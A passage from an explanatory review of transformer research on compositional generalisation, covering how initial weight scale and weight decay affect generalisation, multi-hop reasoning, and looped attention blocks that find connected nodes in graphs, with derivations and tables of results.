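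In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the same group left both 3 4 and 4 3 out of training and also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Some models failed even on familiar pairs, some handled only those, and some also handled the new ones. Small initial weights and strong weight decay made the last outcome more likely.

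### Smaller is not always better

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, disputes the advice to make the initialisation scale as small as possible. In this version of the task, each of eight symbols rearranges 16 objects, so the order of the two symbols matters. The two-layer models trained on 45 of the 64 pairs. At a moderate initial scale, all 12 runs were at least 84% accurate on the remaining pairs. At less than half that scale, only 8 of 12 runs exceeded 50%.

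For a layer with 64 inputs, Ali's moderate scale corresponds to s ≈ 0.48 and the smaller one to s ≈ 0.67. Zhang, Lin and colleagues would therefore count the scale that worked best for Ali as large. Ali explains the failures with a simplified model in which small weights slow the composing circuit's growth but not memorisation, so training may end before the circuit forms. The different tasks and network sizes may also explain part of the disagreement.

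Without weight decay, accuracy on new pairs stayed at about 15% for every initial scale. When Ali applied weight decay for only a quarter of training, accuracy reached up to 93% if that quarter was in the middle, but stayed at 15% if it was at the start. Delaying the start of the early period by 100 of 20,000 steps raised average accuracy to 61%. This sensitivity to timing did not appear on modular arithmetic or on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands into actions.

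### Was graph search tested?

None of these studies tests a model on searching a graph in the prompt. The closest test in the 2024 paper uses PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about hierarchies of concepts. Models with small initial weights and strong weight decay learned faster and generalised better. But the models only had to judge whether a given chain of reasoning was correct, not find one. The comparison also changed the initial weights and the weight decay together.

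Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, study a task closer to following a path, although the graph is stored in the model's weights. The model learns single facts, such as who wrote a novel and where that author was born, and then has to name the city where the novel's author was born, a kind of combined question it never sees in training. Lin and colleagues found that it also needs training examples that map the author to the same author. Without them, the model can represent the author as an answer differently from the author as the subject of a question, and then the two facts do not connect. They prove that a simplified network fails on combined questions without these examples and succeeds with them.

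Accuracy fell as the number of relations per subject rose from one to nine, but more slowly with small initial weights. Small initial weights and strong weight decay each brought the internal vector for "the novel's author" closer to the vector for the author. However, the question includes both relations, so the model never has to choose which edge to follow.

These findings also may not carry over to all failures on graphs, because small initial weights help against memorisation, which is a problem when the model sees the same training examples repeatedly. Saparov and colleagues generated new graphs throughout training, so their failed models had no fixed training set to memorise. Xu and colleagues' small transformer did memorise its training graphs, so small initial weights and weight decay are more promising in that setting.

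### Using one block many times

Saparov and colleagues suggest looped transformers as a possible remedy. These apply the same layers repeatedly, so depth can be added after training without adding weights. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied paths in trees, tested how much depth can be added this way. They trained one attention block with K loops to find all connected pairs in undirected graphs, then froze its weights and ran it for a different number of loops, T.

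The input is a matrix P that describes a random walk. In a graph made of paths, the walk crosses each available edge with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays where it is. The entry in row i, column j of Pᵐ is the probability that a walk from i is at j after m steps. The walk never leaves its component, and after many steps it is equally likely to be at any node there. The training target, Π, is the matrix of these long-run probabilities.

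In each loop, the block replaces its current matrix H with

normalise(H W Hᵀ H V)

where W and V are the trained weights and normalising divides each row by its sum. The attention is linear, with no softmax, and the loss is the squared distance between the final matrix and Π. The model therefore does not learn by next-token prediction, and every pair of nodes supplies a training signal.

Because H appears three times, one loop turns P into P³, the next turns it into P⁹, and so on. This is the same tripling that gives Ye and colleagues' model its capacity of 3^L. The weights can interfere with it, though. Let N be the number of nodes and E the matrix with 1/N in every entry, which treats all nodes as equally connected. If training treats all node names alike and the weights start in a suitably symmetric, positive form, they keep the form

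W = a(I − E) + bE and V = c(I − E) + dE

Of these four numbers, only the ratio γ = ac/(bd) affects the output. After t loops, the block has computed

H = u · P^(3ᵗ) + (1 − u) · E, with u = γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2)

If γ is 1, the result is exactly the random walk. If γ is slightly below 1, each loop mixes in more of E, which contains no information about the graph.

### The ratio that training selects

Let q be the value of u after the K training loops. The average loss is

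½ · [κ(1 − q)² + δq²]

Here κ is the average number of components minus one, and δ measures how far the random walk still is from its long-run probabilities after 3^K steps. A larger q keeps the components apart, but it also preserves the unevenness that remains within them. The best compromise is q = κ/(κ + δ), which means

γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Yang and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to this value. Unless δ is zero, the value is below 1, so training makes the block blur the graph slightly. The blurring is harmless at the training depth but accumulates when the block runs for longer.

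In their main example, they trained a block with three loops on eight separate paths of four nodes. In this case κ is 7 and δ is about 0.0015, so γ is about 0.99998. They then tested it on two separate paths of 16 nodes. To decide whether nodes i and j are connected, they compute the score

H(i, j) / √(H(i, i) · H(j, j))

and answer "connected" if it exceeds 0.5. The scores in the table follow from their formulas.

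| Loops | Steps of the walk | Score for the two ends of one path | Score for nodes on different paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 177,147 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With three or four loops, the walk from one end of a path has hardly reached the other, so the block misses real connections. With six loops, it labels every pair correctly. With eleven, so much of E has built up that the block wrongly connects the two separate paths. Yang and colleagues write that the block fails with fewer or more than six loops, but their formulas give correct answers for five to ten.

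### How far the window extends

More training loops leave a smaller δ, which brings γ closer to 1 and moves the upper end of the window outwards. In an experiment with 8,192 nodes, blocks trained on paths of 13 nodes solved test paths of up to 18 nodes when trained with three loops, 56 with four and 1,000 with five. With six, the block solved paths of 4,096 nodes, the longest tested. But a block trained with five loops on paths of 93 nodes could solve only those of up to 32. As in Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on graphs that were too hard for the model's depth impaired what it learned.

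The group chose the number of test loops that worked best on the test graphs, so these lengths show what a block can do with the right number of loops. The group also proves that, under certain conditions, one can choose a suitable number from the training data alone.

### When more loops make training harder

A deeper block has a better optimum but may never get there. The gradient for γ contains the slope of q, which is

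e · γ^(e − 1), with e = (3^K − 1)/2

This slope depends on both the number of loops and the starting value of γ:

| Training loops | e | Slope at γ = 0.96 | Slope at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 8.1 | 38.5 |
| 6 | 364 | 0.00013 | 253 |
| 8 | 3,280 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 123 |

When training starts from about 0.96, a block with eight loops gets almost no gradient, because its output is almost entirely E and hardly changes when γ does. In gradient descent experiments on paths of four and eight nodes, blocks with up to four loops converged from this start, while those with six or eight stayed on the initial plateau. Raising the learning rate either left them there or made training unstable.

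Yang and colleagues also trained all the entries of both matrices with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. With the smaller computing budget, the block with four loops did best from the same initialisation. With ten times that budget, the blocks with four and six loops solved every test graph, but the block with eight loops still did not improve. When γ started at about 0.999, the blocks with four, six and eight loops all succeeded on the smaller budget.

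Starting γ at 0.999 sped up training, but it also supplied most of the algorithm in advance. At γ = 1, an untrained block already computes the random walk exactly and can solve any of these graphs if it runs for enough loops. Untrained blocks were also much stronger when γ started at 0.999.

The shrinking gradient shows how depth and initialisation can together produce a plateau even though a good solution exists. It may not have held back Saparov and colleagues' models, which had separate weights in each layer and a residual stream that carries information past every layer, whereas this looped block overwrites its entire state on each pass.
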